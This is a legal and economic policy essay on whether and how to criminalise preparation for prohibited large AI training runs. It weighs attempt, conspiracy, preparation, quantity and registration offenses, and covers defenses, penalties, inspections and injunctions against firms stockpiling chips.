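*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations that help decide whether a state should regulate a danger in advance or make people pay for the harm afterward: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue that person, and what each system costs to run. The second consideration, ability to pay, strongly favors early action on AI, since no company could pay for a worldwide disaster.

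*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) shows why punishing a dangerous act itself can deter more people than punishing only the harm it causes, even when harm is unlikely. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the person a benefit of 50. If people pay only when harm occurs, the threat deters only those with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A guaranteed fine of 100 for the act itself would deter anyone with assets of at least 50.

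The gap is much wider for a rare catastrophe. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the firm has assets of $1 billion and expects to earn $200 million from the model. If the firm has to pay only after a disaster, its expected payment is $1 million, which would hardly affect its decision. If it were sure to be fined more than $200 million for the run, it would expect to lose money by going ahead.

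But this is an argument for banning the run, which the target offense already punishes whether or not the model does any damage. To justify punishing preparation as well, one must also argue that the penalty for the run would not deter enough people. It may not deter a firm that expects to escape detection or believes its model will make it too powerful to punish.

Even then, Shavell generally favors prevention when sanctions don't work. If polluters are hard to catch, the state can fence off the reservoir. If a firm with few assets could do great harm, a court can forbid the dangerous activity by injunction. For chips, the state could monitor large clusters and order a suspected firm not to start its training run, without having to convict anyone.

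### A short crime with a long preparation

If only the run were a crime, investigators would have about three days to catch a firm with 100,000 H100s in the act.

Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing attempts strengthens deterrence, because offenders then risk punishment even if they cause no harm. The police also have more chances to find offenders when a crime takes a long time to prepare. Suppose investigators have a 40% chance of discovering a plan during the preparation and, if they miss it, a 30% chance of catching the offenders during or after the run. If only the run is a crime and carries ten years in prison, a planner's expected sentence is three years. If preparation carries the same sentence, the chance of punishment rises to 58% and the expected sentence to 5.8 years.

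Punishment also discourages second attempts. If the authorities could stop a firm but not punish anyone, its directors could sell the chips and try again through another company, having lost only some money and time.

However, an early arrest leaves a court with less evidence of whether the firm would have completed the run. The firm might have run out of money, failed to get the cluster working or dropped the plan. Shavell thinks courts with imperfect knowledge of an attempt should consider how likely it was to succeed, which suggests a lighter sentence for early preparation. If the sentence for preparation were four years instead of ten, the expected sentence in the example would be 3.4 years, only slightly more than if preparation were legal. Most of the benefit of discovering the plan early would then come from preventing the run.

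The economic argument is also weaker when the state knows less about what a person will do. Shavell suggests that if officials can't tell whether someone carrying a gun will threaten anybody, it may be better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. Officials who see only a purchase order for chips know even less about the buyer's plans.

He also observes that safety regulators tend to choose rules that are easy to check and clearly worthwhile. They require hotels to install sprinklers but don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. A duty to register large clusters would be like the sprinkler rule. A ban on having more chips than a business "needs" would be like a rule about the wood, because officials would have to second-guess how each firm runs its business.

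### People who can still change their minds

A stockpile of chips can't do harm until its owner makes a further choice. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan see this as a reason not to punish the owner yet. Ferzan (2013) explains in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* that they think criminal liability should begin when a person consciously releases a risk of unjustified harm to others. Until then, the person can avert the harm by deciding not to cause it, and any punishment rests on a prediction about what the person will do. In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan conclude that the present law of inchoate offenses punishes people who have yet to perform a culpable act.

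Their view could delay punishment even longer than the English law of attempt does. The directors can stop a training run with a single command. If the danger comes only from the finished model, they have released no risk when they start the run, and perhaps none halfway through. If a model could escape or cause damage during training, they would become culpable sooner.

Antony Duff, another philosopher of criminal law, replies in a passage Ferzan quotes that a person who keeps an intended murder weapon, a forged financial statement or information for making a bomb has something "dangerous in ways I cannot completely control". He argues that the person's bad reasons for having it can't justify that risk.

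Duff's reply doesn't fit chips in boxes very well, because thieves who stole them would probably sell them to someone with an ordinary use for them. It fits much better when a working cluster already has the forbidden run configured, because an impatient engineer could start the run without permission.

The reply is also stronger when several people are involved. A founder working alone can end the plan by changing their mind, but a director of the secret planner can't, because the others may go ahead anyway. By agreeing to the plan, each director has helped create a risk that they no longer fully control, which is a good reason to punish a conspiracy earlier than a plan made by one person.

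Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer whom Ferzan also quotes, takes a position between these two. He thinks someone who acts with criminal intent should not be convicted before taking a decisive step toward causing harm. People should have the chance to change their minds, out of conscience or because they lose their nerve. For an attempt, he would require "both a proximate act and a high level of culpability and commitment".

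Under that standard, a court should acquit the secret planner of attempt if the police arrested its directors when they ordered the chips, but could plausibly convict if the police waited until the directors had a forbidden run ready to start. A renunciation defense would meet part of Ashworth's concern, but it wouldn't help people arrested before they had time to reconsider.

### When intent makes an ordinary purchase wrong

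Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch would allow earlier punishment in some cases. Their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which Ferzan reviews, begins with the usual way of deciding whether to make risky conduct a crime. The legislature weighs how serious and likely the harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and checks that the law would not violate rights such as privacy.

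Simester and von Hirsch think this isn't enough for what they call remote harms, which include harms that occur only if somebody makes a further choice. The legislature must also show that the earlier conduct is wrong in itself. Banning something harmless because it might tempt the same person to commit a crime later treats a competent adult like a child. If the later choice would be someone else's, the first person must be involved in it, for example by encouraging the crime or by supplying a product whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower but not a car. In borderline cases, the law should require proof that the person intended the product for a crime.

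Chips are more like cars than flamethrowers. On this view, a legislature shouldn't make it a crime merely to own 10,000 of them, but it could punish someone who bought them for a forbidden training run.

Ferzan doubts that intent makes so much difference. If a ban on owning burglar's tools treats people as unable to control themselves, she asks, why doesn't a ban on owning them with intent to burgle? A person who intends to commit a burglary can still decide against it.

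One answer is that a state that acts on the directors' signed plan is taking them at their word rather than assuming that they will give in to temptation. Ferzan argues similarly that someone who forms a criminal intention and acts on it has no standing to complain if others take the intention seriously and intervene, but she thinks this permits the state only to stop them, not to punish them. She and Alexander compare such intervention to self-defense, in which people may use force against an attacker before the blow lands.

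Ferzan would go further than Simester and von Hirsch in punishing people who help others commit crimes. She asks why someone who gives a fellow prisoner a knife, knowing he means to stab a guard, should escape responsibility because they didn't want the stabbing. She would ask whether the risk they took was unjustified. The test supplier's risk might be, since its manager suspected a crime and could easily have asked the customer a few questions.

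*The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* opposes punishing people merely for influencing the criminal choices of others. Its example is laws against passive begging, which some defend on the theory that visible beggars make an area look unpoliced and so attract serious criminals. The supplier differs from a beggar because it has specific information about one customer and provides what that customer needs for the crime. Even so, a manager who only suspected something has done much less wrong than the directors who planned the run. A duty to report suspicious orders, with a modest penalty for ignoring it, would fit that lesser wrong better than a conviction for helping to prepare the run.

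### Officials with too much choice

When a crime is easy to prove, police and prosecutors can choose whom to pursue. In *Policing Possession*, Dubber (2001) argues that American officials have used possession offenses this way against people they regard as dangerous. He compares these offenses to the old vagrancy laws, which let the police arrest almost anyone they considered undesirable. New York had at least 153 possession offenses when he wrote, and they accounted for one in five of the prison and jail sentences its courts imposed in 1998. He describes the case of Charles Apprendi, who fired shots into the home of a Black family in an otherwise white neighborhood but was sentenced for three counts of possession.

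In *Is prevention better than cure?*, a study of Spanish law, Alonso Rimo (2021) argues that the growth of preparatory offenses reflects a wish to punish people for being dangerous rather than for the harm their acts have caused. Zedner and Ashworth (2019) warn that increasingly coercive preventive laws threaten civil liberties.

Few people who buy 10,000 chips are as vulnerable as the defendants in Dubber's statistics. Buyers on that scale can afford good lawyers, and there are too few of them to fill prisons. The greater danger is political favoritism. Almost every AI company owns chips, so an offense of holding them in "suspicious circumstances" would let a government investigate a firm that had criticized it and leave a friendlier competitor alone. *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues that democratic representation requires citizens to be politically independent of the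 government, and a company that relied on officials' goodwill to stay out of court would have little of that independence.

Precise rules leave officials less discretion, because anyone can check whether a firm has registered a cluster of more than 1,000 chips. But they also cover harmless cases, such as a laboratory that exceeds 10^25 operations to train a weather model.

Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of law, defends some rules of this kind. His example, as Ferzan reports it, is a ban on crossing the median line on a curved highway. Some drivers who cross know that the road ahead is clear, while others are merely lucky that it is. Husak argues that the state has little choice but to apply the ban to both groups, because it has no reliable way to tell them apart.

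Duff offers another reason to punish the driver who knows the road is clear. By ignoring the rule, he arrogantly claims a right to judge risks to other people on his own, which nobody should trust him to do. The same applies to the weather laboratory, whose neighbors can't check whether it is right about its model.

Ferzan is not persuaded by either argument. Even if a legislature can't write a narrower law, a court can still decide that a particular person was in a position to know the act was safe. And if the wrong is arrogance or undermining a useful rule, the punishment should fit that wrong, not the danger the rule was meant to prevent. For the weather laboratory, that suggests a fine for training without authorization, not the sentence for someone who set out to build a dangerous system.

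### Lawful buyers who stay away

A law that punishes preparation can harm people who are never charged. According to the economist Rasmusen, the harms of false conviction include the risk borne by people who fear it and the useful activity they give up as a result.

Suppose the cloud company expects to make a profit of $30 million on chips costing $340 million. If its lawyers estimate a 1% chance of a mistaken prosecution that would cost it the whole investment, the expected loss is $3.4 million, about a ninth of the profit. The company would probably still buy the chips. A more cautious board might not, especially if its members could go to prison. A university president has no profit to weigh against the risk.

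The largest companies would find the law easiest to comply with because they have compliance departments and regular contact with the government. New firms and universities would be more likely to rent chips from those companies or do without. The law could therefore concentrate computing power in fewer organizations, which would make inspection easier but also reduce the competition the largest companies face.

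Fear of prosecution could also discourage companies from keeping records. If someone could go to prison over a configuration file for an illegal run, careful lawyers would tell researchers not to write down cost estimates for large runs. Prosecutors would then find fewer innocent files to misread, but regulators would learn less about what companies were considering.

A clear requirement of criminal intent would reassure many lawful buyers, but not all, because an innocent firm can still look guilty.

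### Why most suspects would be innocent

When a crime is rare, even a good warning sign mostly flags innocent people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 2,000 large chip holders, four of whom are planning a forbidden training run. A warning sign, such as ordering far more networking equipment than the stated business needs, appears in 75% of the planners and 1% of everyone else. It would flag three planners and about 20 innocent holders.

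A regulator who looked for this sign would flag about three of the four planners and about 20 of the 1,996 innocent holders. Only about 13% of those 23 or so suspects would be guilty. The share is low because there are 499 innocent holders for every planner, so flagging even 1% of the innocent holders produces more innocent suspects than guilty ones.

The result depends heavily on how many planners there are, which nobody knows. If there were only one, a suspect would have less than a 4% chance of being guilty, compared with about 60% if there were 40.

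Now suppose that the regulator finds a second sign with the same rates, such as a business with no customers. Suppose also that, within both the innocent and the guilty groups, holders who show the first sign are no more likely than others to show the second. On average, 2.25 guilty holders and 0.2 innocent ones would show both signs, so about 92% of the holders who showed both would be guilty. But the regulator would now miss nearly half of the guilty holders.

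In practice, warning signs are rarely independent, because they often have the same cause. A new cloud company that is building quickly may have no customers yet and order extra networking for future ones. A firm hiding a product from its rivals may buy through a subsidiary and also mislead its landlord. Reports from a supplier and a landlord can even come from the same rumor.

The next table shows how much this matters. It keeps the second sign's rate among the guilty at 75% and changes only its rate among innocent holders who already show the first sign.

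| Innocent holders with the first sign who also show the second | Chance that a holder with both signs is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |

In the last row, the second sign adds almost no information. An investigator who treated the two signs as independent would be 92% sure of a conclusion that was wrong four times out of five.

Signs also become less useful once people know about them. A careful planner would order its networking equipment separately and invent customers, while an honest firm that hadn't read the regulator's list would still look suspicious.

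The best remedy is further evidence that would be unlikely if the first sign had an innocent explanation. Scher and colleagues propose locating chips by combining supply-chain records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Testimony from an engineer who has seen the directors' plan is much stronger evidence than another odd purchase, because engineers at honest companies rarely have such a plan to report. But the engineer might have a grudge, so investigators would still need to see the document.

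### When a suspicion is worth acting on

A 13% chance of guilt may still be enough to justify some kinds of action. Let p be the probability that a holder is planning a forbidden run, B the benefit of acting if the holder is guilty, and C the cost of acting if the holder is innocent. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability that justifies the action:

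p > C ÷ (B + C)

The authorities can act with less certainty of guilt when a mistake would cost an innocent firm less. Suppose that stopping a forbidden run is worth $1 billion and that each action in the table below would stop a guilty firm. An inspection costs an innocent firm $1 million in disruption. A 30-day freeze on 10,000 chips wastes 7.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at an assumed price of $3 each. Permanent seizure without compensation costs the owner $340 million.

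| Action | Cost to an innocent holder | Worthwhile if the chance of guilt exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $1 million | 0.1% |
| 30-day freeze | $22 million | 2% |
| Permanent seizure | $340 million | 25% |

At 13%, the regulator could justify inspecting all 23 suspects and freezing their chips for a month, but not seizing the chips. It should normally inspect first, because an inspection is much cheaper and could clear many of the innocent firms. If the government paid owners for the time their chips sat idle during a freeze, lawful owners would lose less and officials would have a reason to finish quickly.

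With these figures, inspecting all 2,000 holders would be worthwhile even without any warning sign, because 0.2% of them are guilty. If inspectors found the plan only half the time, this would roughly break even. Routine inspection also has the advantage that nobody has to accuse a firm of anything. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which would need approval and monitoring regardless of who carried them out.

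The rule can't determine how dangerous a forbidden run is. Someone who thinks stopping one is worth $100 billion would freeze a firm's chips on a suspicion of 0.02%, while someone who thinks the runs are harmless would never interfere. The rule does show how much of a dispute about enforcement comes from disagreement about the danger.

### Why the same rule can't justify a conviction

The expected-cost rule gives a terrible answer when applied to prison. Suppose that stopping a run is worth $100 billion and that officials value the harm of wrongly imprisoning someone at $50 million. If imprisonment were the only way to stop the run, the rule would permit it when the chance of guilt was as low as 0.05%. A court could then imprison the heads of all 23 suspected firms, knowing that about 20 of them were innocent.

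One flaw in this calculation is that prison is rarely the only way to stop a run. Freezing the chips secures most of the $100 billion benefit. Imprisoning the directors as well adds some deterrence and prevents them from trying again, but this added benefit is much smaller, and a mistaken conviction does much more harm than a mistaken freeze.

The more fundamental objection is that a conviction condemns a person for something they did. Simester and von Hirsch, quoted by Ferzan, hold that people have "a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals". A government can apologize to an innocent firm for an inspection and compensate it for a freeze, but it can't make up for years in prison. Nor should it be able to justify imprisonment just by pointing to a large enough danger.

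Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They don't attach a percentage to that standard, but the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, his ratio requires about a 91% probability of guilt. Two independent warning signs, excess networking and a lack of customers, would just meet that threshold, with one innocent firm convicted for every 11 guilty ones. A court should still acquit if it had no other evidence, because these signs don't show that anyone at the firm decided to break the law.

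Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police have been able to stop and frisk people on weaker suspicion than an arrest requires. Dubber points out that virtually every major Supreme Court case on searches from *Terry* until 2000 involved a possession offense in some way. Combining stop-and-frisk powers with possession offenses is dangerous for lawful owners, because a search that begins with a weak suspicion can end in a conviction for whatever the police find.

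The same thing could happen with chips. If holding a large number without an accepted explanation were a serious crime, inspectors would find a large number at all 23 suspects, and the 20 innocent firms would have to persuade a court that their explanations were good enough. If the crime were preparing a forbidden run, inspectors would have to find evidence of a plan, and they would find none at those 20 firms.

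## Drafting an offense of preparing a prohibited training run

A legislature that has banned large unauthorized training runs could deal with preparation in four main ways. It could rely on attempt and conspiracy, create an offense of preparing with intent, criminalize holding more chips than a lawful purpose explains, or punish owners who fail to register large holdings. The model wording below is illustrative and uses "prohibited training run" to mean an unauthorized run of more than 10^25 operations.

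### Four ways to write the law

The simplest design adds no new offense. It extends the ban to attempts, as Sanders and Casar proposed in their summary, and also to conspiracies:

> *Illustration:* A person who attempts or conspires to carry out a prohibited training run commits an offense.

A preparation offense would apply earlier and cover people who act alone. Section 5 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* supplies most of the wording:

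> *Illustration:* A person commits an offense if the person engages in any conduct in preparation for a prohibited training run, intending to carry out the run or to help someone else do so.

A quantity offense, which borrows from US biological weapons law, requires no proof of a plan:

> *Illustration:* A person commits an offense by knowingly holding accelerators in a quantity that no lawful purpose reasonably justifies.

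Under a registration offense, the owner's purpose is irrelevant:

> *Illustration:* A person who controls accelerators with the combined computing power of 1,000 or more H100s must register their number, location and intended use within 14 days. A person who knowingly fails to do so, or knowingly gives false details, commits an offense.

Suppose the police search all five test buyers and find every relevant document, including the secret planner's signed plan and the waiting firm's minutes. The secret planner has received its chips but not connected them, and it has not registered. The other four buyers have.

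| Test buyer | Attempt and conspiracy only | Preparation offense | Quantity offense | Registration offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret planner | Guilty of conspiracy | Guilty | Doubtful | Guilty |
| Cloud company | Not guilty | Not guilty | Doubtful if many chips are idle | Not guilty |
| University | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Waiting firm | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not guilty |
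| Supplier | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### The wrong and doubtful results

Without a new offense, the law covers the secret planner this early only because several directors made the decision together. A founder who made the same plan alone would probably not have committed a crime yet.

Relying on conspiracy is also controversial. Bernick (2026) calls it a menace to free expression and defendants' rights, traces its use from nineteenth-century strikes to recent cases involving rap musicians, and wants to abolish it. Executives who buy $340 million of chips don't much resemble those defendants. But talk is often the main evidence of a conspiracy, so researchers who discuss a forbidden run might have reason to fear prosecution.

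The waiting firm is the hardest case. A court that followed *Holloway* could treat the directors' conditional decision as intent, which might be enough for conspiracy. The preparation offense also requires conduct in preparation for the run, but the firm uses its chips for lawful work. A court would probably ask whether the firm would have bought as many chips without the contingency plan. If lawful runs needed only 3,000 of its 10,000 chips and the minutes described the rest as a reserve, the purchase was partly preparation. It probably wasn't if lawful runs used all 10,000.

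Convicting the directors seems premature, because the firm is obeying the ban and may never break it. But if they are acquitted, the firm can still start a forbidden run within hours of hearing that a rival has started one. A court order forbidding the firm from starting a run would be a better response than prosecution.

The quantity offense has the worst results. The secret planner's chatbot story would fail, but a better-advised planner would claim to be a new cloud company. The real cloud company could become guilty because demand fell. If it bought 10,000 chips on a reasonable forecast and then lost its largest customer, leaving 6,000 idle, it would hold more chips than its business needs, although its intentions hadn't changed. The university is safer because scientists' applications for computing time show what the machine is for. The waiting firm would have to explain its reserve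 of 7,000 chips, and it couldn't do so honestly without admitting the offense.

No design convicts the supplier. That is right if the alternative is a serious conviction, since its manager only suspected a crime and did not want it to happen. But all four designs also let the manager ship the order and say nothing. The registration law could include a duty for sellers:

> For example, a person who transfers accelerators above the registration threshold must report the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address before delivery, along with any reason to suspect a prohibited training run.

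Officials could compare these reports with the register. A sale of 10,000 chips to a buyer who had registered none would stand out, and nobody would have to guess the buyer's motives.

The registration offense leads to the right verdict in all five cases, but the secret planner is convicted of failing to register rather than of preparing a prohibited run. A penalty that is fair to a company hiding its chips from competitors would be too low to deter directors planning such a run. The registration offense therefore works best alongside a preparation offense, with fines for owners who forget to register.

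Ira Robbins, an American law professor, explains the reasoning behind similar rules for guns and explosives in *Double Inchoate Crimes*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation (1989). Guns and explosives have lawful uses, so some laws require buyers to register them and presume that anyone who avoids the official channels has an unlawful purpose. That presumption would be weaker for chips because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. A missing registration should therefore justify an inspection but not count as proof that the buyer planned a prohibited training run.

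### Which acts should count

The words "any conduct" cover a request for a price and perhaps a note on a whiteboard. A list of acts would give people clearer warning:

> In this illustration, the acts are (a) ordering or acquiring accelerators above the registration threshold, (b) reserving enough computing time for a prohibited training run, and (c) setting up such a run on accelerators the person controls.

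The list of acts leaves out discussing a run, estimating its cost and asking for prices. For a buyer who had to order chips anyway, the list would delay liability by a few weeks at most. It includes ordering chips as well as taking delivery, so the directors could not avoid liability on the ground that the seller was an undercover agent with no chips.

A list of ordinary acts makes the evidence of intent more important. Robbins criticizes laws in Texas and South Dakota that punish holding the parts of a bomb with intent to assemble it. He thinks they are circular, because courts infer the intent from possession of materials that the laws don't define. A chip statute could prevent this:

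> *Illustration:* Ordering, holding or reserving accelerators, in whatever quantity, is not sufficient evidence of intent.

Prosecutors would then need something more, such as the directors' plan, a configuration file with a launch date, or testimony from an engineer.

### How firm the intent must be

*Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, a law journal article, points out that people who commit an inchoate crime usually know they still have time to stop, so their state of mind can't be quite the same as that of someone who has completed the offense. A statute therefore has to specify how firmly a person must have decided to complete the offense.

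Requiring an unconditional decision would be too generous. Almost every plan depends on something, and the secret planner could say that it would go ahead only if the cooling system worked. That condition concerns whether the firm can carry out the run. The waiting firm's condition concerns whether it will break the law at all, so a statute could treat it differently:

> *Illustration:* The person must have decided to carry out the run. A decision that depends on someone else first violating the ban does not count until the person believes this has happened.

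Under this clause, the firm would commit no preparation offense while it waited. If it came to believe that a rival had violated the ban, its next step toward a forbidden run could be a crime. The clause would also have to apply to conspiracy, or prosecutors could still charge the directors with conspiracy based on the minutes of their meetings.

A firm secretly planning a run might record a sham condition in its minutes, such as "if any competitor appears to be considering a similar run". A court could compare the minutes with what the firm did. If the firm had booked engineers for a launch on June 1, its plan did not really depend on what competitors were doing.

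The decision doesn't need to be detailed. Australia's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Act 2018* makes it an offense to prepare for sabotage, whether or not the person has a specific sabotage offense in mind. Similarly, the directors could be guilty before they had chosen a model design, as long as they had decided to exceed the limit.

### Protecting lawful owners

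The prosecution should have to prove the decision beyond reasonable doubt, and the owner should not have to disprove it. Australian sabotage law is a useful model for other defenses. It protects owners and operators of infrastructure who act reasonably, in good faith and within their lawful authority. They need only point to some evidence that they did so, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

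A cloud company needs a similar defense because its customers control what its chips compute:

> *Illustration:* A provider is not liable for a customer's training run if the provider recorded large reservations, reported suspicious ones and obeyed any order to stop the run.

A provider could meet these conditions without reading its customers' code. The defense should not protect a provider that knew about a customer's plan and helped to hide it.

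Researchers need protection for work on paper. A note to the federal biological weapons statute in the U.S. Code (2013) declares that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research. That might influence a judge, but a professor with a cost estimate on a laptop would be safer with a precise exclusion:

> *Illustration:* Writing, publishing or possessing research, code or cost estimates is not preparation unless the person also does one of the listed acts.

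Some scientists will want to exceed the limit for harmless purposes, such as training a weather model. They would need permission in advance, because a defense they could raise only at trial would still expose them to arrest. Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* allows officials to authorize research with otherwise forbidden plastic explosives, and a tribunal can review their decisions. Independent review would matter even more for chips, because a regulator that could refuse permission without giving reasons could favor some companies over others.

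### Reporting the plan and giving up the chips

Someone involved in preparing a forbidden run should have a strong reason to come forward before the launch. American federal law currently provides little. Courts ordinarily don't accept abandonment as a defense to attempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2015), and a conspirator who withdraws is still guilty of the conspiracy. A defense that covered only the preparation offense would therefore be nearly worthless, because prosecutors could charge one of the others. It should cover all three:

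> *Illustration:* A person is not guilty of preparing, attempting or conspiring to carry out a prohibited training run if, before the run passes the limit and before learning of any investigation, the person reports the plan to the regulator and does everything they can to put the accelerators under its supervision.

The phrase "everything in their power" is meant for employees, such as an engineer who can report the plan but can't hand over chips that belong to the firm.

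Australian law provides for surrendering plastic explosives and gives a defense to people who transfer cluster munitions for destruction. Chips don't need to be destroyed, though, and directors would hesitate to report themselves if doing so cost the firm $340 million. The firm should be able to sell the chips to a registered buyer or keep using them under supervision.

A firm could abuse the defense by preparing everything and reporting itself only when it sensed that detection was near. The rule about investigations limits this, but prosecutors may find it hard to prove what the directors had learned. People who report too late for the full defense could still receive a shorter sentence. Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, treats abandoning an attempt as a mitigating factor.

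### Penalties and the decision to prosecute

Legislatures set very different maximum sentences for preparation. In Australia, the maximum for preparing a terrorist act is life imprisonment. Patrick Emerton said in *Terrorism 2* (2021), a Supreme Court of Victoria podcast episode, that the law treats it as "the most serious thing you can do". The maximum for preparing sabotage is seven years, compared with 10 to 25 years for the completed sabotage offenses.

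Britain also sets a maximum sentence of life for preparing terrorism and leaves the grading to judges. The Sentencing Council's draft guideline, *Preparation of terrorist acts*, gives a range from three years to life with a minimum term of 40 years. The secret planner's directors would learn very little from so wide a range about what they would gain by stopping early.

The sabotage law is the better model for chips because someone who has only prepared a run has trained nothing and can still stop. If the maximum sentence for a completed run were 20 years, applying the sabotage law's ratio between the maximum sentences for preparation and for the most serious offense would give preparation a maximum of between five and six years.

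Conspiracy charges could defeat this grading. Section 11.5 of the Australian code, quoted by QLS Proctor (2021), a Queensland legal magazine, punishes conspirators as if they had committed the planned offense. Two people who planned the most serious form of sabotage could therefore face 25 years for agreeing to it but only seven for preparing it. A chip statute should also apply the lower maximum to conspiracy until someone starts the run.

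Requiring a senior prosecutor's consent would provide another check. For sabotage, the Australian Attorney-General must consent in writing before a case can proceed toward trial, and must consider whether the accused's conduct might fall within one of the good-faith defenses. The police can arrest, charge and detain a suspect without waiting for that consent. A similar rule would let them act quickly against a prohibited training run, which might take only three days.

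But an Attorney-General is a politician, and political favoritism is one of the main dangers of an offense that covers AI companies. An independent director of prosecutions would be a better choice where the country has one. The United States has no such office, but Congress could still require approval from a senior official, as it does for federal hate-crime prosecutions.

### Offenses stacked on offenses

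A preparation offense already covers an early stage of a crime, and the general rules on attempt and conspiracy can extend liability even earlier, creating what lawyers call double inchoate crimes. If two directors agree to order chips next month, prosecutors might charge them with conspiracy to prepare. If a founder tries to place an order and the supplier's website crashes, they might charge the founder with an attempt to prepare.

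Charges of conspiring to prepare for a crime arise in practice. In *Alo-Bridget Namoa v The Queen* (2021), the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the appeal of a woman whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to do acts in preparation for a terrorist act. She had argued that spouses could not conspire with only each other.

An attempt to prepare is particularly hard to define. In Australia, an attempt requires conduct that is "more than merely preparatory", according to section 11.1 as reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Attempt*. To convict someone of attempting to prepare, a court would have to identify conduct that was more than merely preparatory to the preparation itself. In 1874, a Georgia court compared attempting to attempt something to "conceiving of the beginning of eternity".

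Robbins thinks courts have made too much of the logical puzzle. Burglary usually consists of entering a building in order to commit another crime, yet every American state he studied treated it as a separate crime. No court had overturned a conviction for attempted burglary for punishing an attempt to attempt. He thinks courts should decide first whether the conduct is dangerous enough to punish, and then whether existing offenses already cover it.

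By that standard, an offense of conspiracy to attempt a crime is unnecessary, because people who agree to try to commit a crime have agreed to commit it. The same is true of most conspiracies to prepare. Directors who agree to buy chips for a prohibited run have agreed on the run itself, so ordinary conspiracy covers them. A broker who agrees only to obtain the chips, intending to help with the run, commits the preparation offense by placing the order.

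A separate offense of attempted preparation is also unnecessary if the statute lists the acts that matter. Robbins recommends that legislatures write an attempt into a particular offense where they want one, as "ordering" does in the list above. Otherwise, courts may disagree about whether the attempt is a crime. The Florida Supreme Court refused to recognize attempted possession of burglary tools, partly because the tools themselves were innocent, as chips are.

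Australia's sabotage law expressly excludes attempts to prepare but says nothing about conspiracies to prepare, which therefore appear to remain possible. A chip statute could exclude both:

> *Illustration:* Prosecutors may not charge a person with attempting or conspiring to commit the preparation offense. A court may convict a person of only one offense of preparing, attempting or conspiring to carry out the same training run.

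Without the last sentence, prosecutors could seek three convictions for one plan and use the threat of a longer total prison term to obtain a guilty plea. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule against multiple convictions for inchoate offenses.

Excluding stacked charges, such as attempting to conspire, can leave a gap if no other offense covers people who try and fail to recruit an accomplice. In *State v. Sexton* (1983), a Kansas man tried to hire two undercover federal agents to kill his estranged wife, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to conspire. The Kansas Supreme Court called his conduct "morally reprehensible" but upheld the dismissal of the charge, because the state did not allow stacked offenses and then had no law against soliciting a crime. The federal solicitation statute covers only crimes involving physical force, so it would not cover a founder who asked an engineer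 to help with a forbidden run and was refused. A legislature that wanted to punish that request would have to do so expressly.

### Steps that need no conviction

Officials could take several steps before anyone faced a criminal charge, the mildest being an inspection. The U.S. Senate bill on data centers, S. 4214, would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. These powers would help enforce the bill's construction moratorium, but they would also suit a register of chips.

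The bill also shows how regulators could find unregistered clusters by their electricity use. Its definition of an AI data center includes sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense server racks or liquid cooling. The secret planner's 10,000 H100s would probably need only about 15 megawatts, less than the same number of newer chips, so finding a cluster of that size would require a lower threshold. An offender could still stay below it by splitting the chips between distant sites, though that would make training harder.

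Scher and colleagues would start monitoring by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. This would test the secret planner's cover story. If the chips were supposed to serve a chatbot, they should be processing customers' requests, and the planner would have to explain a long training run on all 10,000. Their draft treaty would also use challenge inspections, which target a suspected site.

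If an inspection found signs of a plan, a court could forbid the run. Federal law already allows similar orders for biological weapons. Under section 177 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the government can seek a civil injunction against "preparation", as well as against attempts, conspiracies and stockpiles with no apparent peaceful justification. The criminal offense in section 175 doesn't mention preparation, so judges can stop people at an earlier stage than they can punish them.

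An injunction would suit the waiting firm well. A judge could order the firm not to start any run above the limit, whatever its rivals did, and still let it continue its smaller runs. The directors would not get a criminal record unless they disobeyed the order.

When there is no time for a full hearing, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A run on 10,000 H100s needs about 29 days to reach the compute limit, so the court could hold a hearing well before then. A run on 100,000 needs only about three days, and an order alone might not be enough to stop it.

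Officials might then have to secure the equipment. Under section 176, which covers biological agents, officials can obtain a warrant to seize an agent if its type or quantity has no apparent peaceful justification. In an emergency, they can seize and destroy it without a warrant if they have probable cause. To keep it permanently, the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities at a hearing. The owner has a defense if the agent is for a peaceful purpose and its type and quantity are reasonable for that purpose.

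A chip law could copy the warrant and the hearing but not the destruction, since a mistake would cost an innocent owner hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also let officials disconnect and seal only the fast links between racks, which are needed to train a large model. Each rack could still run many finished models for customers, so an honest cloud company would probably lose much less than if the whole cluster were shut down, although customers with large lawful training jobs would have to wait.

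Civil measures can be harsh. Australia's terrorism law, for example, includes control orders, which can require a person to wear a monitoring device, and breaching one is a crime. A chip law could limit its civil powers to equipment and training runs, so that the government could not use weak evidence to restrict a director's movements.

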